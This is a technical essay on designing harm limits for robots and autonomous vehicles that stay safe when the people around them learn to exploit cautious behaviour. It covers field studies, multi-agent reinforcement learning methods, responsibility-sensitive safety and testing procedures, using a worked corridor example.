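*Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) suggests using smaller penalties in place of the threat of a collision, such as sounding a horn at pedestrians or spraying them with water. Soni and Fox similarly suggest coming uncomfortably close to people. These tactics might let a vehicle make progress without hurting anybody, but they still drive people away, and a harm cost that counts only collisions would not record them.

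### Evidence from automated vehicles

The best field evidence comes from self-driving minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, which stopped for any obstacle. Camara and colleagues report that once local people had learned this, pedestrians and other vehicles regularly pushed in front. Some pedestrians did it just for fun, which delayed commuters. According to Camara (2021), some people appeared to learn the rule within a few days and then stepped out deliberately about once every three hours.

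That rate is easy to overinterpret. Camara attributes the finding to Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019), whose *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* analysed 22 hours of video. If the rate comes from that video, it represents only about seven incidents. It is also hard to tell from a recording whether someone stepped out to exploit the vehicle or just to cross. Still, the trials make it plausible that people can discover a stopping rule just by watching.

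Laboratory studies offer more control but less realism. Camara and colleagues had eight pairs of people play Sequential Chicken as a board game, using cards to choose their moves in secret. The players cared more about saving time than avoiding a crash. They collided more often when they played for chocolates, with two for the winner, one for the loser, and none for either player after a collision. Players risk no injury in a board game, so their preferences are weak evidence of how people behave on real streets.

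Soni and Fox asked 27 people to make 20 crossings each in front of a real vehicle. The vehicle chose its speed by playing Sequential Chicken, with a crash treated as a loss of 100 seconds. It moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to walk in small steps. An operator on board could cut the power at any time, and the crossing then counted as a failure.

Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were contested, meaning that the pedestrian and vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these. This share doesn't measure how often pedestrians would naturally go first, because the operator started the vehicle closer after the pedestrian had gone first and farther away after the vehicle had. People became more likely to yield as they got closer, roughly as the model predicts, and this trend is more informative than the 57% figure.

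The model fitted best with a crash cost of only 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that participants may have trusted the operator to prevent a collision, and that the figure may include the discomfort of a near miss. The operator made only three emergency stops in 540 crossings, but the participants involved all said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection. The experiment had no vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show how much more aggressive people would be toward one.

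#### When the operator changes the rule

A company that loses too much time to caution can change how its vehicles drive, as Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has done. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, says in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He says this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because passive cars become disruptive. A pedestrian in the same report says a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had walked past its front. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) lists other examples, including illegal U-turns and rolling through stop signs.

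Ludwick's explanation is about traffic disruption. It fits the freezing problem but does not include pedestrians taking advantage of the cars. Neither report gives figures that would distinguish between the two causes. Because of the change, a pedestrian who learned what to expect from the older, more hesitant cars may misjudge the newer ones.

Even a car that always tries to yield can't always stop in time. The Los Angeles Times column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) recounts how a nine-year-old ran into the street outside a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked hard but still hit the child, who was not seriously injured. With strong braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car at that speed needs about 4 metres to stop once the brakes take hold. Anybody who steps out closer than that is relying on protection the car can't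 provide. A protected agent who trusts the limit too much can therefore increase harm in a way that the constrained agent can no longer prevent.

### Exploiting agents that care about others

Researchers have seen similar behaviour in simulated social dilemmas, which are games where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents, some of which disliked being ahead of the others. In a stateless game, such an agent i maximises

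Uᵢ = rᵢ − (β/(N − 1)) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where N is the number of agents, rᵢ is agent i's own reward, and the sum runs over the others. Hughes and colleagues call this a simple model of guilt, with β setting its strength. In games that unfold over time, they compare running totals of recent rewards instead.

In Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup game, agents earn reward by collecting apples, but apples grow only if some agent leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply. Ordinary selfish learners failed to cooperate. When all five agents felt guilt, two of them cleaned consistently and the group collected far more apples. But cooperation required all the agents to feel guilt, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

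A guilty robot would have the same problem in the corridor. Going while the worker enters puts it 7 ahead of the worker, so with β = 0.5 it gets 2 − 0.5 · 7 = −1.5. Yielding gives it 0, so it always yields to a worker who enters, and the worker earns 3. However, a large enough benefit can outweigh guilt, while a limit holds regardless of the benefit. If a delivery were worth more than 5 to this robot instead of 2, it would go even if the worker entered every time. A robot with a harm limit of 0.1 would still go only 10% of the time, however much the delivery was worth.

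Later work shows one-sided exploitation more clearly. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a learner alongside an agent that always cooperated in the Coin Game, where an agent loses points when the other agent takes its coins. Although designed to encourage cooperation, the learner came to defect every time. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise assumes that rational agents will exploit one that cooperates unconditionally.

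Hughes and colleagues also studied agents that disliked earning less reward than others. In their Harvest game, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many in one place. A single agent with this dislike was enough to protect the supply, because it fined the others for overharvesting. Each fine took 1 unit of reward from the sender and 50 from the target, so the group lost a great deal of reward to punishment. A robot under a harm limit can't freely impose such fines, because a heavy one would harm the worker. Other agents withdraw cooperation instead. Those in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) begin by cooperating, stop if others exploit them and later try to cooperate again. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) continues this line of work.

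### Exploitation or right of way

Calling this behavior "exploitation" implies that the protected agent is taking something it has no claim to. Whether it has a claim depends, like the choice of a baseline for harm, on who is entitled to the corridor. A worker who enters to make the robot back off is abusing a safety rule if the robot is entitled to the corridor, but if the worker is entitled to it, the limit gives back most of what they lost when the robot arrived.

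Millard-Ball's pedestrians are often entitled to the space they take. If they already had the right of way and gave it up only because they were afraid of drivers, a cautious car lets them use it. Journeys then take longer because cars are obeying the law. Where pedestrians have no such right, the same behaviour delays people who do. Millard-Ball describes two ways planners could respond, which roughly match these two cases. They could put up fences, remove crossings and enforce the rules against jaywalking, or they could create more streets for pedestrians and move drop-off points to the edge of commercial districts.

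It also helps to ask whether the person would enter if the constrained agent weren't there. The worker would, because the corridor is the better route. Somebody who steps in front of a minibus for fun wants to make it stop, and would have no reason to stand there without it. An operator could look for this difference by comparing how often people enter the same space with and without a vehicle coming.

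Even a person with a genuine claim may gain much less than others lose. At a limit of 0.01, somebody who values the corridor only slightly more than the detour gains 0.04 while the robot loses 1.98. This is wasteful only if the two rewards are comparable, and a company's lost income may matter less than a person's freedom to walk where they like. The case is easier to judge when the delay affects another person.

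Suppose a colleague is waiting for the robot's delivery and loses w every time the robot yields. Compared with having no limit, a worker who always enters at a limit of 0.1 gains 1.2, the robot loses 1.8 and the colleague loses 0.9w. At a limit of zero, the worker's gain of 2 equals the robot's loss, so any loss to the colleague makes the total worse. The minibus passengers were in the colleague's position, and they could do nothing about the people blocking the road. The stakes for bystanders can be higher. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis have disrupted emergency responses, although Waymo's own data show fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have.

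The company could protect the colleague with a second limit, for example by requiring the robot to go at least half the time. If the worker enters 20% of the time, x = 0.5 meets both limits. If the worker always enters, the robot can't meet both, because it would have to go at least 50% of the time for the colleague and at most 10% for the worker. The worker can therefore make the colleague's limit unattainable without breaking any rule that applies to them.

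## Choosing limits and training methods that survive adaptation

The company can't stop the worker from learning, but it can choose a limit that takes the learning into account. Such a limit should keep expected harm at or below 0.1 even if the worker starts entering the corridor every time. It also shouldn't reduce harm by making the worker give up the corridor. Few designs meet both conditions, and the robot loses most of its reward under those that do.

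### Planning for the worst case

The most cautious design is the worst-case limit, which holds the robot to x = 0.1 whatever the worker does. The company never has to retrain the robot to keep it within the limit, however fast the worker learns and even if somebody else takes over the job. But the robot earns only 0.2 per encounter.

A designer can check a robot policy by holding it fixed and training a simulated worker whose only reward is the measured harm, which is an ordinary single-agent problem. Finding the best policy that passes the check is harder, because each change to the robot's policy can change which worker behavior is most dangerous.

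Sometimes no policy can keep harm within the limit. For example, a person determined to get hurt could run into a robot that has already stopped. The designer then has to assume that some behaviour won't happen, such as people running, and the guarantee depends on that assumption being true.

#### Uncertainty about the floor and about the worker

Much of the research on robustness deals with an uncertain environment rather than an unpredictable agent. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the first multi-agent framework that combines cost limits with worst-case transitions. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) may be any member of an uncertainty set, and the agents prepare for the worst member. The proposed solution is a "robust and feasible Nash equilibrium".

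Suppose the corridor floor is sometimes wet, and a robot that tries to yield slides into the corridor anyway with a probability of up to 0.05. Expected harm can then reach y[x + 0.05(1 − x)]. If the worker enters 40% of the time, the robot has to lower x from 0.25 to about 0.21 to allow for the wet floor. But if the worker then starts entering every time, harm can still reach 0.25. To protect against both the wet floor and a change in the worker's behavior, the robot has to lower x to about 0.053.

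A robust constrained Markov game accounts for uncertainty about the floor, but it assumes that the worker, as one of the players, follows an equilibrium policy. Its guarantee doesn't apply if the worker does something else. A designer can use similar mathematics to account for the worker's behavior by treating the worker as part of the environment. Each worker policy π₂ then produces one version of the transitions and costs that the robot experiences, and the uncertainty set contains all of these versions.

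*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* allows for agents that don't know one another's reward functions exactly. In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, each agent has its own uncertainty set, so one agent can prepare for more uncertainty than another.

Robustness makes the computation harder. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie) shows that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for zero-sum games with a single state, although adding a suitable regularisation term to the rewards sometimes makes it efficient. Robustness can also bring back the duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that strong duality generally fails once a constrained agent has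 to plan for the worst environment, so Lagrange multipliers may miss the best feasible policy. The algorithm it proposes does not use multipliers.

Chang and colleagues use multipliers, alternating them with worst-case planning. Computing their equilibrium exactly is intractable, so they solve a relaxed problem that gives an upper bound. They recover an exact equilibrium only when the relaxation is tight. They tested the method only in a grid world, which is little evidence that it would work in traffic or factories.

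### Letting the robot anticipate the worker

Instead of preparing for every worker, the robot can predict how this one will respond. In Stackelberg terms, the robot is the leader, which commits to a policy, and the worker is the follower. The robot's problem is

maximise J₁(π₁, π₂*) subject to J_c(π₁, π₂*) ≤ d,

where π₂* is the worker's best response to π₁. This is a bilevel problem, because evaluating any policy for the robot means first solving the worker's own problem.

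In the corridor, the solution is x = 1, so the robot keeps the limit by displacing the worker.

#### Results from simulated driving

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng and Gu (2024) train pairs of cars this way, each with its own cost limit. In CSQ, their method for discrete actions, each car estimates its future reward and future cost for every pair of actions the two cars could take. The leader predicts the follower's best reply to each of its own actions, then picks the action with the highest estimated reward that keeps its estimated cost within its limit. The follower then picks its best reply within its own limit. The cars apply these limits in every state, which is stricter than limiting only the total cost expected from the starting state.

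Listing every pair of actions becomes impractical as the number of actions grows, so the second method, CS-MADDPG, uses neural networks to control steering and throttle. The follower's network takes the leader's action as an input, so the leader can calculate how a small change in its own driving would change the follower's. Each car also has a Lagrange multiplier, which changes more slowly than the policies.

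The cars earned a reward of 2 for keeping to a target speed, and in three of the four scenarios the first to finish got 10 and the second got 5. Each collision carried a cost of 5. In the merging task, the follower had to join the leader's road before its own lane ended. After training converged, CSQ had no collisions, while Bi-AC, a leader-follower method without limits, still collided about 10% of the time. At an intersection, CS-MADDPG earned about as much as MACPO and was slightly safer. On a racetrack, where the cars had no finish line to compete for, CS-MADDPG earned several times as much as the other methods.

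The leader usually received more reward than the follower. When merging, it mostly sped up and left room behind it. In the roundabout, it often took the shorter inner lane and forced the follower onto the outer one. Zheng and Gu suggest that the leader's dominance helps training converge by reducing the number of possible equilibria. That dominance is a drawback when the follower is the agent being protected, because a cost that counts only collisions doesn't include the follower's longer route. The experiments also trained both cars with one algorithm, so they don't show how a leader would treat a person who learns in some other way.

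The order of moves within an encounter also matters. If the worker sees what the robot does before choosing, the worker enters only when the robot yields, so harm is zero for every x. The robot still does best by always going. If the robot can see the worker and stop in time, the worker can enter every time, earning 3 while the robot earns nothing. Neither case involves a collision, so a harm limit doesn't affect who gets the corridor.

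#### What the leader has to know

According to *CoNav-UAV* (2026), a study of drone navigation, some existing methods need the follower's objective to be differentiable with respect to the leader's policy, and others need to know that objective or be able to query the follower's best response. The large models in *CoNav-UAV* could not meet any of these requirements, so the study trained the leader and the follower alternately. *TSC* (2026) extends the idea to traffic by letting each car treat its higher-priority neighbours as leaders, whose policies stay fixed while it improves its own.

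A harm limit should hold for every best response, because a follower with several equally good responses may not choose the one that suits the leader. The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the common assumption that the follower will. At x = 0.25, a robot making this assumption would predict no harm, but a worker who entered every time would raise harm to 0.25.

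If the designer doesn't know what the worker wants, the worker's behaviour may reveal some of it. In *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, Ren and Kamgarpour (2026) infer the agents' cost functions and the multiplier on their shared constraint from an observed generalised Nash equilibrium. In their example of a car that turns sharply, separating the two helps show whether the driver wanted to turn or was avoiding another car. Their method requires a known constraint and known system dynamics, and it assumes no duality gap. Several sets of cost functions can explain the same behaviour, in which case the algorithm picks one.

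This ambiguity is severe once the robot has displaced the worker. If the robot always goes and the worker always detours, an observer learns only that the worker prefers the detour to a collision. The worker would detour whether a clear corridor was worth 3 or 300 to them.

### Leaving a margin between retrainings

A company that retrains its robot regularly only has to allow for what the worker might learn in the meantime. If the worker now enters with probability y and that could rise by at most Δ before the next retraining, the robot can use

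x = d/(y + Δ),

with y + Δ capped at 1. At y = 0.5 and Δ = 0.3, x is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Expected harm starts at 0.0625 and reaches 0.1 only if the worker uses up the whole margin. The robot earns 0.25 per encounter, compared with 0.4 if it took no account of drift.

The margin also has to cover measurement error. If the company estimates y from 100 encounters, the estimate could easily be off by 0.1. Adding that 0.1 to Δ lowers x to about 0.11.

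A margin also reduces learned avoidance, because it keeps the robot from taking the corridor as soon as the worker hesitates. The worker gains by entering when x is below 0.25, which with the margin happens when y is above 0.4 − Δ. With Δ = 0.3, this threshold for y falls from 40% to 10%, so the worker who started at 35% and stopped using the corridor within four weeks would have continued using it. If Δ is more than 0.4, x stays below 0.25 even when the worker never enters, so anyone who tries the corridor again will find it worth using.

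#### How fast each agent learns

The right margin depends on how fast the worker learns and how often the company retrains. Under the learning rule used earlier, y rises by at most 0.2 a week, so weekly retraining needs a margin of 0.2 and fortnightly retraining needs 0.4. A company that knows the rule exactly can set x higher, because a higher x also slows the rise in y. At y = 0.5, it could set x at 0.18 for a week, compared with 0.143 under the 0.2 margin.

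If the company never retrains, the margin has to cover every possible change, which brings x back to 0.1. A margin therefore gives the robot extra reward only while the worker's habits are still changing. Once the worker enters every time, the robot earns 0.2, the same as under the worst-case limit.

The robot's learning pace is easier to control than the worker's. If the robot starts at x = 0.1 and learns more slowly than the worker, it has to stay there, as described earlier. If it starts at x = 1 and lowers x slowly, the worker will have left before it becomes safe to enter. A robot that learns slowly should therefore start from the cautious end.

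Margins fail when behaviour jumps. A new shift of workers could raise y from 0.5 to 1 overnight, and a robot at x = 0.125 would then cause harm of 0.125. This breach is modest only because y started high. If y had started at 0.1, with Δ = 0.3, a jump to y = 1 would raise harm to 0.25.

### A floor under the protected agent's reward

Unlike the designs so far, a reward floor directly addresses whether the worker can still use the corridor. It requires the worker's expected reward J₂ to be at least f, alongside the harm limit.

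A worker who always detours earns 1, so a floor of 2 excludes that outcome. Of the three equilibria in the corridor, only (0.1, 1) remains, where the worker earns 2.2. The harm limit is still needed, because if the worker always enters, the floor alone would permit x up to 0.125 and equal harm.

With both requirements, the robot ends up at x = 0.1, just as it does under the worst-case limit. The results differ when the worker values the detour at 3.5 and a clear corridor at only 3, because that worker will stay out whatever the robot does. A robot with a floor of 2 can then enter the corridor every time, since the worker gets 3.5 and nobody gets hurt. The worst-case limit would still limit it to entering 10% of the time.

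#### Actual reward or attainable reward

The floor can apply to what the worker earns now or to what they could earn by adapting. The robot may be unable to meet the first kind. If the worker enters only 20% of the time, they earn 1.4 even when the robot always yields, so the robot can't meet a floor of 2 until the worker changes how often they enter.

Training would still push in the right direction in that case. The floor can have its own Lagrange multiplier μ, which rises while the worker earns too little. The robot then maximises

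J₁ + μ(J₂ − f) − λ(J_c − d).

Increasing x lowers the worker's reward by 8y per unit, so a large enough μ makes the robot yield. The worker can then learn that the corridor is safer and enter more often.

But if y is already zero, the term 8y disappears. Nothing the robot does affects a worker who never comes, so μ can rise forever without making the robot yield. The company would have to put the floor in place before the worker leaves, or write it in terms of the attainable reward:

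max over π₂ of J₂(π₁, π₂) ≥ f.

In the corridor, this requires x ≤ (3 − f)/8, whatever the worker is doing now. It also stops the worker from making the robot violate its limit by refusing to enter.

Both versions need a measure of how well off another person is, which is hard to get. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) explain in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* that inferring other people's objectives is still an open problem, especially with several agents. An objective may mix safety, effort and personal taste, and the usual methods assume that people choose nearly optimally. An error in the measure can greatly change how often the robot yields. If a clear corridor is worth only 2 to the worker, a floor of 2 forces the robot to yield every time.

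Choosing the floor also means judging who is entitled to the corridor. A floor of 1 guarantees the worker only the detour, and a floor of 3 guarantees them the corridor.

### Limits that assume reasonable conduct

A worker who knows about the limit can use it to push the robot aside. One response is to hold the robot to the limit only while the worker behaves reasonably:

J_c(π₁, π₂) ≤ d for every π₂ in R,

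where R is the set of reasonable policies. If R contains every policy, this is the worst-case limit.

The best-known version is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is based on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others may be unable to avoid one that swerves. If every car followed the RSS rules, there would be no accidents.

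Part of the case for RSS is that testing can't keep up with a changing system. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving, and it would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one way of driving may still miss how people react to another.

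A simplified following rule shows what "reasonable" means. Two cars travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 70 metres to stop. If the front car never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, it needs at least 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 45 metres is enough. The rear car will still hit a front car that stops in 20 metres, but stopping that quickly requires braking harder than the rule assumes.

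#### What the proofs establish

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that the RSS rules prevent collisions in the longitudinal direction (along the road), and extends the proof to working code.

A guarantee about blame is weaker than one about harm. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) proves that a car following the policy will not be responsible for an accident. But it defines a responsible car as one that failed to follow the policy during a critical period before the crash, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definition. It is harder to show that somebody is responsible for every accident. With reaction delays, the two cars can have different start times for the critical period, and it isn't obvious that such a period always exists.

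In the corridor example, much depends on where the boundary of R is drawn. Suppose the company decides how often a reasonable worker may enter the corridor, and the robot enters as often as that decision permits.

| Highest reasonable y | Robot's x | What the worker learns to do | Actual harm | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Always enter | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Always enter | 0.2 | 1.4 |
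| 0.2 | 0.5 | Never enter | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, harm is twice the limit, but the robot still complies because the worker enters more often than the company considers reasonable. In the last row, the worker has lost the use of the corridor. A real rule would more likely specify who goes first than how often someone may enter, but the boundary it sets would have the same effect. The exemption should also be narrow, so that it can justify a robot entering more often but not hitting a person it could have avoided.

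#### Who decides what is reasonable

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS distinguishes assertive driving from aggressive driving, and that the distinction depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave some parameters to be settled in discussions with regulators. This seems better than leaving them to the manufacturer, which benefits whenever the rules require more of everyone else. The choice also affects pedestrians and workers, who are less likely to take part in those discussions.

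Another approach is to learn the line from behaviour. Remy and colleagues define responsibility as how far an agent will depart from what it wants to do in order to keep a shared safety constraint. In their model, each agent i has a desired action uᵢ* and a weight γᵢ. Leaving out some smaller terms, a safety filter chooses the actions that minimise

Σᵢ γᵢ(uᵢ − uᵢ*)²

while keeping everyone safe. A larger weight makes it more costly for an agent to give way, so that agent carries less responsibility. For example, suppose two cars must slow down by 4 metres per second between them. With weights of 1 and 3, the first slows by 3 and the second by 1.

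Driving data don't record responsibility directly, so Remy and colleagues adjust the weights until the filter's actions match what drivers in the INTERACTION dataset did. Their model gives a range of possible weights for each scene, because people don't always resolve the same situation the same way. It also allows some violation of the safety constraint, at a penalty, so the filter doesn't strictly guarantee safety.

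An earlier version, *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023), assumes that all agents obey the shared constraint. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) describes the learned weights as a way to express vague social norms as numbers people can interpret, and leaves their use in designing robot policies to future work.

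Shares of responsibility learned from data reflect who gives way, even when someone else should. If a company collected data after the robot had driven the worker out, the worker would appear to accept all the responsibility for avoiding collisions, and a robot trained on those shares would treat the detour as the worker's duty. Data from before the robot arrived would avoid this problem but wouldn't show how people share space with robots.

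### Keeping every step safe

All of these limits can apply to average harm, but a limit on the average still allows an occasional serious accident. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, require safety in every state the agents visit. They define safety with a function h(s) that is zero or positive in acceptable states and negative in unacceptable ones.

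It isn't enough to avoid unacceptable states one step at a time. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything, but no policy can save it. The agents have to stay inside a controlled invariant set, a set of states from which they can remain safe forever. To find one, Li and Azizan calculate a safety value,

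V_h(s) = min over t of γ_h^(t+1) · h(s_t),

where s_t is the state after t steps and γ_h is a discount factor. The value is negative if the agents' policies ever lead to an unacceptable state.

Each agent has two policies. Its safety policy is trained only to raise the safety value. Its task policy earns reward, but inside the safe set it may choose only actions from which the safety policies could still keep every agent safe. Outside the set, it copies the safety policy. The agents update one at a time, as in MACPO, so ten agents with five actions each compare only 50 options per state instead of nearly ten million.

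Li and Azizan prove that this procedure converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium when the agents share a reward and the environment is deterministic. Updating agents one at a time can miss part of the safe set. For example, two robots may never learn to avoid a collision if both must turn at the same moment and turning alone doesn't help.

#### From the proof to neural networks

Agents can't list the safe actions when actions are continuous, so the practical algorithm, MADAC, goes back to Lagrange multipliers and loses the strict guarantee. Li and Azizan tested it on three simulated robots with five random seeds, dividing control of each robot between agents in two different ways. The robots had to move fast without falling over or exceeding a speed limit or, in the ant's case, without spinning too fast or hitting walls.

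MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and by the end of training it broke the constraints no more often than either. In the ant tasks, its reward was close to that of HASAC, which has no constraints. But early in training on one robot, MADAC heavily violated the speed limit, while MACPO had fewer violations. MADAC is built on HASAC, a strong learner, so some of its reward advantage may come from HASAC rather than from how MADAC handles safety.

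#### When the protected agent isn't part of the team

The safety policies cover the whole team, so the robot's safety may depend on the others getting out of the way. In the corridor, if the worker's safety policy is to detour, the robot can go every time and still count as safe. But it would hit a worker following another policy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) deals with an opponent instead of a teammate. In each state, it limits the agent to actions that keep the agent inside a robust invariant set, a set of states where it can stay safe against the opponent. Under this restriction, the corridor robot would have to yield every time, as it would under a harm limit of zero. A robot that could see the worker coming would need to yield only when the worker approached.

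Players with separate interests can sometimes stay safe while they learn. In *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026), players with their own goals adjust their decisions continuously. They choose multipliers on a shared limit so that the room left under it never shrinks faster than a fixed proportion of what remains. They therefore slow down as they approach the limit, and they never cross it. Unlike the log barrier of Jordan and Kamgarpour, this method reaches the exact equilibrium.

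However, every player has to follow the procedure, starting from a feasible point. The limit must also be a sum of linear terms, one for each player, which rules out the corridor's xy. The method suits machines sharing a power supply better than a robot and a person who might collide.

### A table for choosing

The results below show the behavior that the two agents settle into in the corridor after both have adapted. The drift margin starts from y = 0.5, and under the reasonable-conduct rule the worker is expected to enter at most half the time.

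| If the designer... | Suitable design | Result in the corridor | Harm | Worker's reward | Robot's reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can't predict the worker | Worst-case limit | x = 0.1, y = 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | The robot rarely gets to go |
| knows what the worker wants and accepts displacement | Robot as leader | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | The worker loses the corridor |
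| expects slow changes and retrains often | Drift margin of 0.3 | x = 0.125 at first, then x = 0.1, y = 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | A sudden change can break the limit |
| wants to preserve the worker's access and can measure its value | Harm limit with a reward floor of 2 | x = 0.1, y = 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | A wrong estimate of the worker's reward misplaces the floor |
| has clear and fair rules of conduct | Limit for reasonable conduct | x = 0.2, y = 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Harm can exceed the limit without any breach by the robot |
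| controls every agent and can't accept any harm | Step-by-step safety, as in Li and Azizan | One proceeds and the other stays out | 0 | 3 or 1 | 0 or 2 | It fails if one agent ignores the procedure |
| can't accept any harm and doesn't control the worker | Robust invariant set | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | The robot may never get to go |

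## Testing whether the limits hold once everyone keeps learning

A robot's training record can show harm within the limit right up to the day it starts work. But that record depends on how the worker behaved during training, so a company that wants to know what happens afterwards has to test for it. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Run the robot with the partners it trained with, and measure the harm to each of them separately.
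2. Freeze the robot's policy and retrain the protected agents against it, from several starting points.
3. Let all the agents learn, varying how fast and in what order they update. Record the worst harm along the way as well as the final average.
4. Compare each protected agent's reward with a baseline, such as what it would earn without the robot.
5. Run the robot with partners it has never met.

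The first step takes little effort and catches ordinary training failures. It needs a separate cost for each agent because a shared cost may not show which agent was harmed. For example, Aydeniz and colleagues use a team cost that is 1 whenever something unsafe happens, regardless of which agent it happens to.

### Three robots and one worker

In this example, three corridor robots go 10%, 20% and 50% of the time, and a worker enters half the time during the first step. The harm limit is 0.1, and the company also sets a reward floor of 2, the least it wants the worker to earn after adapting. Each robot's policy stays frozen while the worker retrains.

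| How often the robot goes | Harm before retraining | What the worker learns | Harm after retraining | Worker's reward after retraining | Highest harm with any partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | Always enter | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.10 | Always enter | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | Never enter | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the 10% robot passes every test. The 20% robot earns twice as much and exactly meets the limit before retraining, so a company that measured harm only then would prefer it. If the company measured harm only after retraining, it would prefer the 50% robot, which earns the most and causes no harm by that measure, but the problem with that choice shows up in the worker's reward.

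The worker earns 3 without a robot. The 10%, 20% and 50% robots reduce this by 0.8, 1.6 and 2, respectively. The first two losses come entirely from collisions, and the third comes entirely from avoiding the robot.

To find this baseline, the tester has to let the worker adapt to an empty corridor, which takes one extra training run in a simulation.

### Retraining the worker against a frozen robot

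Standard reinforcement learning can search for a best response to a frozen policy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use this idea to test game-playing programs. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of player 1's policy is based on the shortfall

δ(π₁) = v* − J₁(π₁, b(π₁)),

where v* is the reward player 1 would get if both sides played perfectly, and b(π₁) is the opponent's best response to π₁. Calculating b(π₁) exactly means working through the whole game, which is impossible for chess or Go. Timbers and colleagues instead train an opponent that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The trained opponent may miss the best response, so its winnings give only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is.

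In two small games, the trained opponents found between 86% and almost 100% of the exactly calculated exploitability. In a larger version of poker, they found only 69% against a player who always calls, even though that policy is very simple. Ordinary matches can reveal much less, and in one of the small games a nearly optimal player won just 30% of what it could have won from a weak opponent.

The method had mixed results against AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. In chess, the trained opponent could exploit an early version but not versions with more training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the opponent never won a game against the stronger versions and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, their version of AlphaZero beat two established programs every time, but the trained opponent still learned to beat it reliably.

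#### From winning to causing harm

For harm, the trained partner is the simulated worker from the worst-case check, whose only reward is the harm cost. The result is again a lower bound:

J_c(π₁, π̂₂) ≤ max over π₂ of J_c(π₁, π₂),

where π̂₂ is the policy the partner has learned. If the partner pushes expected harm above the limit, the robot has failed the worst-case test. If it doesn't, a better-trained partner might still succeed. The tester should also record how much training a partner needs to break the limit, since a robot that fails after ten encounters is a more urgent problem than one that fails after a million.

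Most workers don't want to get hit, so the tester also needs a partner that maximises the worker's own reward. The harm measured in this run is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the worker may be only partly trained. With the 50% robot, a partly trained worker who still enters 20% of the time suffers harm of 0.1, whereas a fully trained one suffers none. With the 20% robot, a partly trained worker enters less often than a fully trained one would, so the test underestimates the eventual harm.

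It is easy to stop training too early when the worker has little to gain from changing. Suppose the robot goes 24% of the time and the worker starts by entering 40% of the time, so expected harm is 0.096. Under the weekly learning rule used earlier, the worker's entry rate rises by less than one percentage point a week. Expected harm is about 0.12 after ten weeks, but after 75 weeks the worker always enters and expected harm is 0.24.

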